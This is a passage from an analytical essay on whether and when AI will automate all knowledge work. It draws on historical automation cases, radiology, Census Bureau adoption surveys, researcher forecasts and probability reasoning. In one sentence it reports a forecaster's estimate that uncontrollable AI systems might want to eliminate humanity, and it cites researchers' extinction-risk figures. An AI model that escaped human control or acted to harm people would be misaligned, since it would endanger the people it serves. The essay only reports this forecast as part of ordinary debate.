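Tests measure how well AI does a piece of work, but not how employers respond once a machine can do it. Past automation is one guide to their response. Since 1950, machines have taken over a great many tasks in the United States but have almost never eliminated a whole occupation. They sometimes took most of a century to take over a task completely.

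### One occupation out of 271

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) examines what had happened by 2010 to the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, but the paper attributes only one disappearance, that of elevator operators, largely to automation. According to Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, another 32 occupations, such as boarding-house keeper, disappeared because demand for them fell, and five, such as telegraph operator, because their technology became obsolete.

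If automation kept eliminating one in 271 of the remaining occupations every 60 years, it would take about 11,000 years to eliminate half of them. That figure is not a sound forecast, because the machines of those 60 years each did a narrow range of tasks, whereas one general AI system might learn most office work. Although the count is good evidence of what employers do with narrow machines, it is weak evidence of what they would do with a general one.

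The count also leaves out a lot of automation, because an occupation stays on the list as long as some people still do it. In the nineteenth century, machines removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth. Each weaver could then make fifty times as much, but the number of weavers rose because cloth became so cheap that people bought more than fifty times as much.

An occupation that grows while machines take over its tasks may still shrink later. Bessen's *Automation and Jobs* follows the US textile, steel and car industries over two centuries. In all three, automation first raised employment and later reduced it, because buyers eventually had enough. Somebody with two shirts will buy more when the price halves, but may not once they own forty.

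Computers have followed the early part of this pattern. From 1980 to 2013, employment grew about 1.7% a year faster in an occupation with average computer use than in one with none. Much of this growth was offset by job losses in other occupations in the same industry. Graphic designers with desktop publishing software, for example, took over the work of typesetters. After allowing for such losses, Bessen estimates the gain at about 0.45% a year.

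He also checked a prediction from 2013. The Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, with a group of machine learning experts, had judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and auditors. Three years later, none of them was fully automated. Either the experts had misjudged the technology or employers faced large obstacles to using it. Either explanation is a reason to be cautious about lists of tasks that AI could supposedly do.

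Elevator operators were unusual because their job was mostly one task, and they had little else to do once passengers were willing to press the buttons themselves. Inventors had built an automatic elevator by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one. The case shows that employers will eliminate a whole occupation when a machine can do nearly all of it, and that customers' discomfort alone can delay this by half a century.

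### Telephone operators

Telephone operators' work was closer to knowledge work. They took a caller's request, worked out a route, connected the wires and timed the call for billing. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) studies how AT&T, the dominant US telephone company, replaced them with machines.

Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented mechanical telephone switching in 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service reached 32% of the company's network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978, about 90 years after Strowger's invention and almost 60 years after the company began installing dial telephones.

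For the first 30 years, the machines were not good enough. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The equipment did not match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. AT&T's engineers then expected it to reduce the need for operators by 70% to 80%.

AT&T also had to rebuild much of its business, because it had designed its telephones, directories, prices and billing around operators. Callers in big cities asked for an exchange by name and then gave a number, but a dial had only numbers. The company solved this by putting letters next to the digits, so callers could dial the start of the exchange's name. It then had to teach millions of customers to dial, and some resented doing it themselves.

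Cost was the main reason for the later delay. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. A town with 450 subscribers has about 100,000 possible connections, while a city with 45,000 has about a billion. Connecting calls by hand therefore became very expensive in cities but stayed manageable in small towns, where machines saved little. If dial service spread at a steady rate during the 1930s, AT&T was halfway through the conversion around 1936, 17 years after it started, and the second half took another 42 years.

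In 1940 Congress heard a warning that "in a few years" telephone service would be "thoroughly and completely mechanized". The warning was right about the outcome but more than three decades too early, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect of an easy call. AT&T's example also shows that machines can eventually take over a task everywhere, even one connected to nearly everything else a company does.

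But completing it took a decision by only one company, AT&T, which had a near monopoly, rather than by every employer in the world. The machines also took over only one of the operators' tasks, connecting local calls. The occupation shrank enormously but survived, so Bessen's count does not include it.

In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross compared US cities that switched to dial telephone service at different times. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were as likely to have jobs as those who had entered before it, because clerical and service work grew. But women who were already operators were more likely to be in a lower-paid occupation or no longer working ten years later. The clerical jobs that absorbed the younger women are knowledge work, so they would not be available if AI took over all of it.

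### Radiologists since 2016

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), he thought it was "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more active radiologists. Their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% from the year before, and employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026.

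Official statistics are too imprecise to track the number of US radiologists from year to year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated 31,960 in May 2023, with a margin of error of about 10% either way. Arizona State University's careers page *Radiologists* gives a more recent figure of 32,450 and projects 34,120 by 2035. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* reports that the number may grow by 26% or more over three decades.

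Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. That narrower prediction was more accurate, since Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance at it. But radiologists also advise other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. AI has also helped make scans cheaper and faster, and radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

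An article on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Radiology automation does not generalize to other jobs*, objects that the number of radiologists is a poor measure of demand because their supply is artificially limited. If hospitals want 40,000 radiologists but can find only 32,000, demand could fall by 20% without any radiologist losing work. This is a good reason not to rely on headcount. But if demand had fallen that much, pay would probably have stopped rising and vacancies would have become scarce, and neither has happened.

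The article also reports that patients cannot use this software without a doctor. It examined ten randomly chosen AI products and found none that patients could legally use by themselves. Radiology may therefore be a poor guide to work such as translation or bookkeeping, where customers can buy the software themselves.

Hinton, a leading expert, was largely right about what AI would learn to do but wrong about what hospitals would do with it. His mistake is a reason to doubt predictions of when work will be automated. It is weak evidence about whether radiologists' work eventually will be, because lawmakers could change the payment rule, AI could learn the other tasks, and demand for scans could stop growing.

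### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau has asked businesses about AI since September 2023. It sends a survey to about 200,000 of them every two weeks (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). It has changed the wording of its main question twice. The figures below come from Tabarrok (2026, *AI and Employment*) and a table in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

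| What the Bureau asked about | Period | Firms answering yes |
|---|---|---|
| AI in producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| The same | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| AI in any business function | Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same | Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| "Super Intelligence" in any business function | Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| The same | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

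Most of the jump in November 2025 came from the broader question, not from new users. The October 2026 change followed an executive order that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". After the change, the share of firms answering that they did not know rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, according to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*. Nobody has established that the new name caused the rise.

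The best guide to the trend is the period between the two changes, when the share of firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points in less than 11 months. If it kept rising at that rate, every firm would be using AI by late 2035. But a firm counts as a user if it used AI once in two weeks to write an advertisement, so knowledge work could be far from fully automated even if every firm used AI.

Firms seem to predict their own AI adoption quite well. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, with 22% expected six months later. The actual figure that summer was between 21% and 22%. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), which covers December to May, reports that between 20% and 23% of firms expected to be using AI within six months.

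Other surveys find much higher adoption, largely because they count different things. The Census Bureau counts a café with three staff and a bank with 50,000 as one firm each. Weighting firms by employment in the working paper raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%. By October 2026, about 41% of firms with at least 250 staff used AI, compared with 23% of firms with one to four. Workers may also use AI without their employer counting it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a survey in which about 41% of individuals used generative AI for work in November 2025.

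Most firms that use AI use it in limited ways. In the working paper, 57% of these firms used it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

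### What firms report about jobs

The Census Bureau has twice asked firms how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the latest round, from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.3% of firms said AI had increased employment, 2.0% said it had reduced employment, and 95.7% reported no change. Tabarrok's assessment is that things have gone well so far.

Most of those firms were not using AI, so the figures understate its effects among users. If every firm that reported a change was one of the 18% using AI, about 11% of users cut jobs and 13% added them. The answers are also imprecise. Two years earlier, when about 5% of firms used AI, 5.4% of all firms said it had changed their employment. Those two questions covered different periods and uses, but nearly every user is unlikely to have gained or lost staff.

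Other surveys also find small effects. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported no effect on employment or productivity over three years. 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026, in Bulgarian) describes a version of the study revised in October 2026, with nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries. By then 78% of firms used AI, but executives still reported essentially no change in employment. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 graduates of its small business programme, 84% of AI users reported no change in their workforce because of AI, 6% had cut jobs and 5% had added them, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

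These answers can miss jobs that AI eliminates at other firms. Suppose a restaurant stops paying the accountant's practice and does its books with software. The restaurant truthfully reports no change in its workforce, while the practice loses a client and may blame weak demand. In PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring*, small businesses that frequently used AI estimated that it saved them 16% of revenue on outside services, but that they lost 7% of revenue because their customers were using AI instead of them.

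AI can also move work between countries. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* cites Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who has heard that firms in places such as the Philippines use AI to lower their prices. An American company that loses business to them might cut staff without linking the cuts to AI.

The working paper suggests that job losses may grow as firms use AI more thoroughly. Firms that used AI in more business functions, or invested more in running it, were more likely to report employment decreases. After accounting for those two factors, firms whose workers used AI for more of their tasks were no more likely to report decreases. These are only correlations, and firms already planning cuts might also have spent more on AI.

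### Young workers and skipped hires

A firm can shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, 10% of them leave each year, and AI allows it to replace only half of those who leave. After five years it has about 770 employees. The people harmed are those it would otherwise have hired, many of them young. In the PYMNTS survey, small businesses were about four times as likely to have skipped a hire because of AI as to have laid someone off. Some employers have told the Federal Reserve that even modest use of AI would let them leave vacancies unfilled or skip a year of entry-level hiring.

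The best-known evidence on young workers comes from a Stanford University study published in November 2025. It found a 13% decline in early-career employment in the jobs most exposed to AI, according to Transformer. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in these jobs 19% below that of their peers, but found no widespread displacement.

This is the clearest sign so far that AI may be reducing employment in knowledge work. But the most exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, so a gap between them does not prove that AI caused it. Software companies, for example, may have hired fewer graduates because borrowing became more expensive.

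Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap could lead to different outcomes. Firms that stop training juniors will have fewer experienced staff in twenty years, which would give them a stronger reason to automate senior work too. Or they might find they still need experienced people and start hiring juniors again. In the PYMNTS survey, 23% of small businesses said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a human to do the work, and 14% said they were now paid to correct AI output.

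### The heaviest users

Companies' spending on AI is very uneven. Inc. Russia (2026) reports October figures from Ramp, a financial platform that tracks payments by more than 85,000 American companies. The median company spent $16.32 per employee per month on AI. Among the 1% that spent most, the median was about $10,200, 625 times as much. According to Ramp's chief economist, about 1% of the companies account for 80% of the sample's spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, and its data exclude free tools and subscriptions that employees buy for themselves.

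Most of this spending is on programming. Engineering departments accounted for 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose. But customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, so AI can spread quickly into a new kind of work once firms find it useful.

AI laboratories are even heavier users. The median OpenAI researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day, or about $50,000 a month at list prices, which is five times the median for Ramp's top 1%. The laboratories' staff know the models well and get new ones first, and few laws reserve AI research for people. If OpenAI's researchers still do a task themselves, the most likely reason is that the agents can't do it well enough, whereas a hospital might have other reasons, such as legal restrictions or staff who don't know the models well.

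OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 35% of its researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks without help in October. If a researcher had only tasks of that length and lost no time to failed attempts, she would do the other 65% herself and get about 1.5 times as many tasks done as before. A laboratory could then do the same amount of research with about two-thirds of its researchers, or it might keep them all to do more research.

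These figures are self-reported, and OpenAI sells the agents it is assessing. Naam's 16-minute limit for reliable work is calculated from the same data. It is consistent with these figures because it requires an 80% success rate. An agent that completes a third of long tasks is useful to a researcher who can check the results, but it cannot replace her.

The slow improvement that Naam sees in these data may hide faster progress if researchers give the agents harder work as they improve. Suppose agents complete 40 of 100 tasks one year, and researchers then replace those tasks with 100 harder ones. If the agents complete 40 of the new tasks, their score stays the same even though they have improved. To measure the trend, OpenAI would have to keep testing its agents on the same tasks.

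If progress really is slow even at OpenAI, where law and habit hold back AI least, full automation will probably come later than AI labs expect, but it could still come.

### Employment before a task disappears

Employment figures from the early stages of automation can be a misleading guide to what happens later, as they were for telephone operators. In 1920, the year after AT&T introduced its first dial telephones, the US telephone industry employed about 140,000 operators. By 1930, dial service had reached 32% of AT&T's network, and the industry employed nearly 190,000. The number of operators had grown by about a third in the first decade of a change that ended with machines connecting every local call.

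Small job losses today are therefore compatible with AI eventually doing all knowledge work, but one would also expect them if AI remained a useful tool that people needed to supervise. Transformer similarly says that the data so far fit either an ordinary technological change or the early stages of something far more disruptive.

Large job losses would be just as ambiguous. Suppose an economy has 100 million knowledge workers and loses 10% of the remaining jobs every year. After 20 years, about 12 million would be left. The decline might continue until nobody had such a job, or it might stop at five million workers whose customers insist on a human. The employment figures would be the same in both cases until they reached five million, about eight years later.

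## What surveys and forecasters say

The employment figures so far fit either outcome, so many people look to expert forecasts instead. Some surveys and forecasters give enough detail to roughly estimate the chance that full automation will ever happen, which a forecast's headline year doesn't show. Most of these surveys and forecasters leave more doubt than their headline years suggest.

### Two questions, decades apart

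AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times. Each time, it asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. The table shows the years by which respondents, as a group, gave each outcome a 50% chance.

| Survey taken | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
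| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Most of these figures come from Grace and colleagues. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the 2016 estimate for occupations, which was 122 years away. The latest pair of figures comes from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the edition that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

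Forecast dates depend more on whether a survey asks about tasks or occupations than on when it was run. Between 2016 and 2024, the date moved 19 years earlier for tasks and 40 years earlier for occupations. Within any one survey, the dates for tasks and occupations differ by at least 56 years.

Forecasts also depend on whether respondents supply years or probabilities. In 2023, half the respondents received probabilities and supplied the years, while the other half received years and supplied the probabilities. The first group gave an even chance that machines could do every task within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group. Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate, so they average the two.

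Before answering, people who were asked about occupations considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have made the obstacles to automation more vivid. Physical work is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because many of the jobs they named were knowledge work. The largest group was computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, followed by the sciences with 77.

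Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, suggests that respondents may expect people to bar AI from at least one job, or expect someone somewhere to keep working. If so, the answers about occupations are partly forecasts of deployment, and the gap is a sign that researchers expect AI to be able to do every job long before it is allowed to.

Whatever the cause, few respondents could have had a settled estimate before they saw the question. Grace and colleagues mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of the existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how the question was asked.

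### Researchers who doubt it will ever happen

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (2024), Adamczewski re-examined the raw answers from 2023. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that every occupation would be automatable within 50 years, by 2073, which was the latest date in that question. At least 15% of respondents put the chance at zero. In the question about tasks, the latest date was 40 years away, and the median answer was 50%.

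A low chance by 2073 is compatible with near certainty by 2300, so these answers don't show how many respondents thought full automation would never happen. Respondents who gave years could type "never" instead of a number, and Grace and colleagues recorded those answers as 100 million years. For occupations, the average time until a 90% chance was about a million years, which is what one "never" in every hundred answers would produce, or about four people out of roughly 390. For tasks, the same calculation gives about 0.5% of answers.

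In October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. Only four (3.9%) thought nobody could achieve it, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Another 22.3% thought it already existed, which shows that AGI by this definition is a much lower standard than the automation of all knowledge work.

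These percentages count people, so they leave out the doubts of researchers who named a date but thought "never" was possible.

Fitting curves to survey answers can also understate doubt. Adamczewski cites a respondent who saw a 90% chance within 150 years. The smooth curve that Grace and colleagues fitted to this person's answers reaches 99.98% by then, which reduces the remaining doubt from 10% to 0.02%. Such errors make little difference to the combined results, but they matter when estimating the probability of "never".

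Researchers are also more divided than the combined results suggest. One large group thinks it nearly certain that every occupation will be automatable by 2100, and another thinks it nearly impossible. The average of their forecasts reaches 50% in 2116 but does not reach 80% until 2843. Adamczewski prefers to combine the two questions and use the median respondent's forecast, which is a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103. Even then, a quarter of respondents put the chance by 2103 at 25% or less. He also found that the media and other writers have reported the earlier dates for tasks far more often than the later dates for occupations.

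The question about tasks also told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". It therefore took for granted the premise about continuation and much of the premise about survival. Even if every respondent had answered 100%, the survey would have supported only conditional inevitability. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave an average chance of about 18%, and a median of 10%, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Most such disasters would probably come after AI had become very capable, so they count mainly against the deployment endpoint.

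### Asking whether as well as when

Surveys and forecasting tournaments that report only dates do not show how likely participants think it is that advanced AI will never arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the dates from one such tournament. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at predicting events, gave a median date of 2060 for advanced AI, with a 90% range from 2035 to 2120. Experts gave 2046, with a range from 2029 to 2097.

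Surveys are more informative when they ask separately whether something will happen and, if so, when. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that AI reaches the capability endpoint before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance that it does so by 2055.

The forecaster gives a 70% chance that full automation happens this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it happens by 2055. The overall chance by 2055 is therefore 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. The overall chance reaches 50% only at a later date, when the forecaster's chance of arrival, assuming it happens this century, is about 71%. A headline that gave 2055 as the expected year would leave out the 30% chance that full automation doesn't happen this century.

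The remaining 30% includes both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all. If half of it were for arrival after 2100, the probability of arrival at any time would be 85%. The probability that employers stop paying people for knowledge work could still be much lower, because the forecast covers only what AI is able to do.

### Two forecasters who differ about the date

Scott Alexander is also uncertain. He forecasts a 75% chance that AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2045, an easier standard than full automation. In *My AI Opinions*, he says he does not go higher because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything", because he gives some weight to the general rule that dramatic predictions fail, and because he wants to leave room for intelligent people who expect slow progress, such as Narayanan and Kapoor.

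He lists more specific problems as reasons for delay. AI may improve more slowly near the top of the human range, where there is less to train on. It may be unable to learn continuously on the job, and a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 may slow its progress. Any of these problems could be permanent, but he does not say how likely that is. His 25% is mostly an allowance for error in general rather than for any particular obstacle.

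To estimate the lag before AI does half of those jobs, he starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. AI has spread faster so far, so he gives even odds that the lag will be less than ten years. He attributes nearly all of the chance of a longer lag to regulation. He declines to say when the chance reaches 75%, because he thinks other changes will have made the idea of diffusion obsolete by then. His forecast therefore doesn't include the chance that AI never does even half of the jobs.

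In Alexander's most likely scenario, AI reaches his standard in 2031 and does more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s. Adding his two medians gives a later date, around 2044, because the medians also account for many slower scenarios. He also thinks there is a 20% chance that the first AI systems people could no longer stop will want to eliminate humanity. If they succeeded before firms had handed over their knowledge work, the world would never reach the deployment endpoint.

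Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project on dates, although he prefers the later estimates within the group. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November update, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". If he followed the group, his dates would probably move earlier, but his fear of being fundamentally wrong would be no less reasonable, since the group could be wrong in the same way.

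Ege Erdil, one of the founders of Mechanize, expected slower progress. In a 2025 essay he gave a median of about 20 years to the full automation of remote work, and about a 30% chance that it would happen within ten. He used Nvidia's revenue as an indicator of how much the world spends on AI. Wages for work that people could do remotely total roughly $20 trillion a year. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent percentage rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years. But he expected growth to slow, as it did for internet companies, whose revenue doubled every year in the 1990s and then grew about ten times more slowly.

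Erdil reached a similar date by looking at computing power. He expects that in 20 years, spending of $10 trillion a year could give data centres about ten times the computing power of all human brains. He doubts that using AI systems as AI researchers could bring the date much closer, because they would still need chips for their experiments and data from the real world.

These are all reasons to expect a later date. Spending and computing power take time to grow, but nothing in Erdil's argument would stop automation before it is complete, and he co-wrote the Mechanize essay that calls it inevitable. By about 2045, he gives a 50% chance and Alexander gives 75%, for the easier standard, so the forecaster with the lower number is the one who has called full automation inevitable.

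### How much weight the forecasts can bear

The surveys' results depend on who replies. In 2023, 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part, and in December 2024 only 10% did, giving 1,580 usable responses. Grace and colleagues checked whether people with unusual views were more likely to reply to the 2023 survey, and found no sign of a bias that would change the results much. But both surveys recruited people through published papers, and the leading AI companies now publish less. Portfolio notes that these companies' staff are probably under-represented.

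Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, describe a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents gave even odds of human-level AI around 2040 to 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on building general AI, and only 29 were among the most cited AI researchers. People who choose to work on general AI probably think it more achievable than their colleagues do. Yet the survey's even-odds date is close to 2042, the date a much broader group gave in 2024 for AI doing every task.

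AI researchers know more than most people about whether machines could do the work of a judge or a therapist, but not about whether the public would allow it.

Some of their shorter forecasts can now be checked. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 19 years to research and write a high-quality machine learning paper. The near-perfect score on FrontierMath's hardest problems in 2026 suggests that the 22-year forecast was much too long, although solving a set problem is not the same as finding a theorem worth publishing. The failed NeurIPS papers suggest that the 19-year forecast could still be right.

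Forecasts for single tasks also changed less than those for all tasks together. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates for 32 tasks moved one year earlier on average, while the date for all tasks together moved 13 years earlier. Part of the difference arises because a task expected in eight years cannot move 13 years closer. But ChatGPT also came out between the surveys, and the larger change may reflect researchers' mood as much as anything they had learned about the last few tasks.

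Individuals with a good record are hard to find because the survey respondents keep changing. Only 45 of about 740 people in the 2022 survey had also taken part in 2016, according to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*. Superforecasters do have records, but mostly on questions that can be settled within a few years. Their median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and scores them over time, according to *Bloomberg*, Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that economists, technology workers and forecasters expect significant advances in AI by 2030, and that the fastest progress could reduce the share of people in the labour force. By the early 2030s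 it will be clear who judged the speed of change well. That will be only indirect evidence of who is right about whether AI will take over the last human jobs, since a person can judge how fast AI is improving and still misjudge where it will stop.

Forecasters can't build a track record on whether AI will ever do all knowledge work. They often measure accuracy by the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Everyone who said 100% will get a perfect score of zero if AI one day does all knowledge work, but if it never does, their forecasts may never be scored as wrong.

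## Observations that would count against inevitability

A prediction that nobody can score can still become less believable. If you search your desk for a letter that is probably there, each empty drawer makes it less likely that the desk contains the letter at all. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) uses the example of a desk with eight drawers and an 80% chance that the letter is in one of them. That chance falls to 67% after four empty drawers and to 33% after seven.

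Waiting for AI to do all knowledge work resembles this search, with years in place of drawers.

### What a long wait does to the probability

Let p be the eventual probability, the chance that full automation ever happens. Let F(t) now stand for the chance that it happens by year t, given that it happens at all. If year t arrives and employers still pay people for some knowledge work, the eventual probability becomes

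p(1 − F(t)) / (1 − pF(t))

The numerator is the chance that full automation happens after year t. The denominator is the chance that it hasn't happened by year t, which includes the chance that it never will.

Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that full automation will happen one day and thinks that, if it does, it has a 75% chance of happening by 2060. If it has not happened by then, the forecaster's confidence that it ever will should fall from 95% to about 83% (0.2375 / 0.2875). The table shows the result for other starting probabilities.

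| F(t) when nothing has happened | Starting at 80% | Starting at 95% | Starting at 99% | Starting at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75% | 93% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 67% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 75% | 50% | 83% | 96% | 100% |
| 95% | 17% | 49% | 83% | 100% |

The fact that full automation hasn't happened yet is weak evidence against inevitability until most of the likely dates have passed. A forecaster who is 95% confident that it will eventually happen should still be about 90% confident if their median date passes without it. The fact that AI has not taken over all knowledge work by 2026 should therefore barely lower the confidence of anyone who expected it around 2045.

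Someone who starts out 100% certain of a claim won't become less confident, whatever the evidence. Falk and colleagues give the example of Sherlock Holmes, who is sure that one of six plaster busts of Napoleon contains a pearl. If he smashes five and finds nothing, he only becomes certain that the pearl is in the sixth. Holmes would have to admit his mistake if the sixth were empty too, but a prediction without a date never reaches that point, because it could always come true later.

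As a search goes on without success, the chance of succeeding on the next try can also rise while the chance of ever succeeding falls. In the desk example, the chance that the letter is in the next drawer rises from 10% at the start to 33% when only one drawer is left. Similarly, a forecaster could become more confident that full automation, if it ever happens, will happen in the next few years, while becoming less confident that it will ever happen. This happens only if the forecaster thinks there is a date after which full automation is no longer possible.

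### Moving the date after each miss

A forecaster can avoid lowering p by changing F afterwards. In 2060 the forecaster might say the work was harder than anyone had realised, and that the chance of finishing by then had really been 25%. The formula then gives 93% instead of 83%. If the forecaster does this at every missed date, p stays high however long the wait.

Moving the date is sometimes right, because a delay shows that progress is slower than it might have been. Suppose the forecaster had originally thought two schedules equally likely, a fast one with a 95% chance of full automation by 2060 and a slow one with a 20% chance, which makes F(2060) 57.5%. If 2060 passes without full automation, there is a 94% chance that the slow schedule is the true one, if full automation is coming at all, so the expected date moves much later. But p also falls, from 95% to 89%, so it is a mistake to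 move the date without lowering p.

In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains what is wrong with this. People who reason consistently should not be able to predict which way they will change their minds. The forecaster who gives 2060 a 75% chance expects a 71% chance of being fully convinced in 2060 and a 29% chance of having fallen to 83%, which averages out at 95%. If the forecaster would stay at 95% after a miss, the average would be nearly 99%. Confidence would then rise on good news and never fall on bad news, so the forecaster would have no reason to be at 95% today.

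Forecasters can fix this by writing down both p and F in advance, but hardly any published forecast does. So far the temptation has been small, because each survey of AI researchers has given an earlier date than the last for machines that can do every task.

### Multiplying the premises

Evidence about the five premises can change the probability of full automation much sooner than waiting can. If ability, continuation, cost, permission and survival each have a 95% chance of holding, given that the ones before them hold, the chance that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. The capability endpoint does not need permission, so its probability is about 81%. Anyone who is 95% sure of full automation has to be about 99% sure of each premise.

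Yudkowsky distrusts calculations of this kind. He warns of a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a modest probability and multiplies them into a tiny one. His example, according to a wiki entry on the fallacy, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. By late March Trump had passed four of them. At 50% for each of the remaining two, his chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%.

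Silver had not allowed for how much he would learn about Trump by watching him win four times. Forecasters may also overlook ways to skip a stage. Trump skipped one by collecting enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party's convention. And because people like to give middling probabilities, a sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more stages. Yudkowsky writes that he has never reasoned this way and calls it "a doomed methodology".

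The multiplication is sound, so Yudkowsky's warning applies to the numbers being multiplied. Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics, the freezing of bodies for later revival, would work, and Yudkowsky used the estimate as a particularly bad example of the fallacy. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agrees that people can misuse the method.

The five premises are less open to this criticism than Silver's stages, because full automation needs all of them, whichever route it takes. The one possible exception is an AI nobody controlled, which could take over knowledge work without legal permission or customers' consent. Silver's other mistakes are easier to repeat. Someone who doubts that AI will ever match people may carry that doubt into their estimate for cost, which should assume that AI already matches people and that companies have had decades to make it cheaper.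 Under those assumptions, 95% may be too low for cost, but it may be too high for survival, because a catastrophe is more likely if companies keep developing AI than if they stop.

The number of premises is also a choice. Splitting each of the five into four smaller ones, each given 95%, would lower the combined probability to 36% even though nothing in the world had changed. So 77% is not an estimate of how likely full automation is. The calculation is more useful in reverse, to find how sure a person has to be of each premise to reach a given confidence in the conclusion.

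Believers in inevitability can make the opposite mistake, which the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy* describes. Suppose that five research methods each have a 40% chance of producing AI that can do all knowledge work. The chance that at least one succeeds is 92% if they succeed or fail independently, but still 40% if one obstacle would defeat them all.

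### What would weaken each premise

The table lists observations that should lower confidence in full automation, or at least change its expected date. The periods are rough guesses at how long it would take to tell a lasting obstacle from a temporary one.

| Premise | Observation | How long it would have to last | What it would change |
|---|---|---|---|
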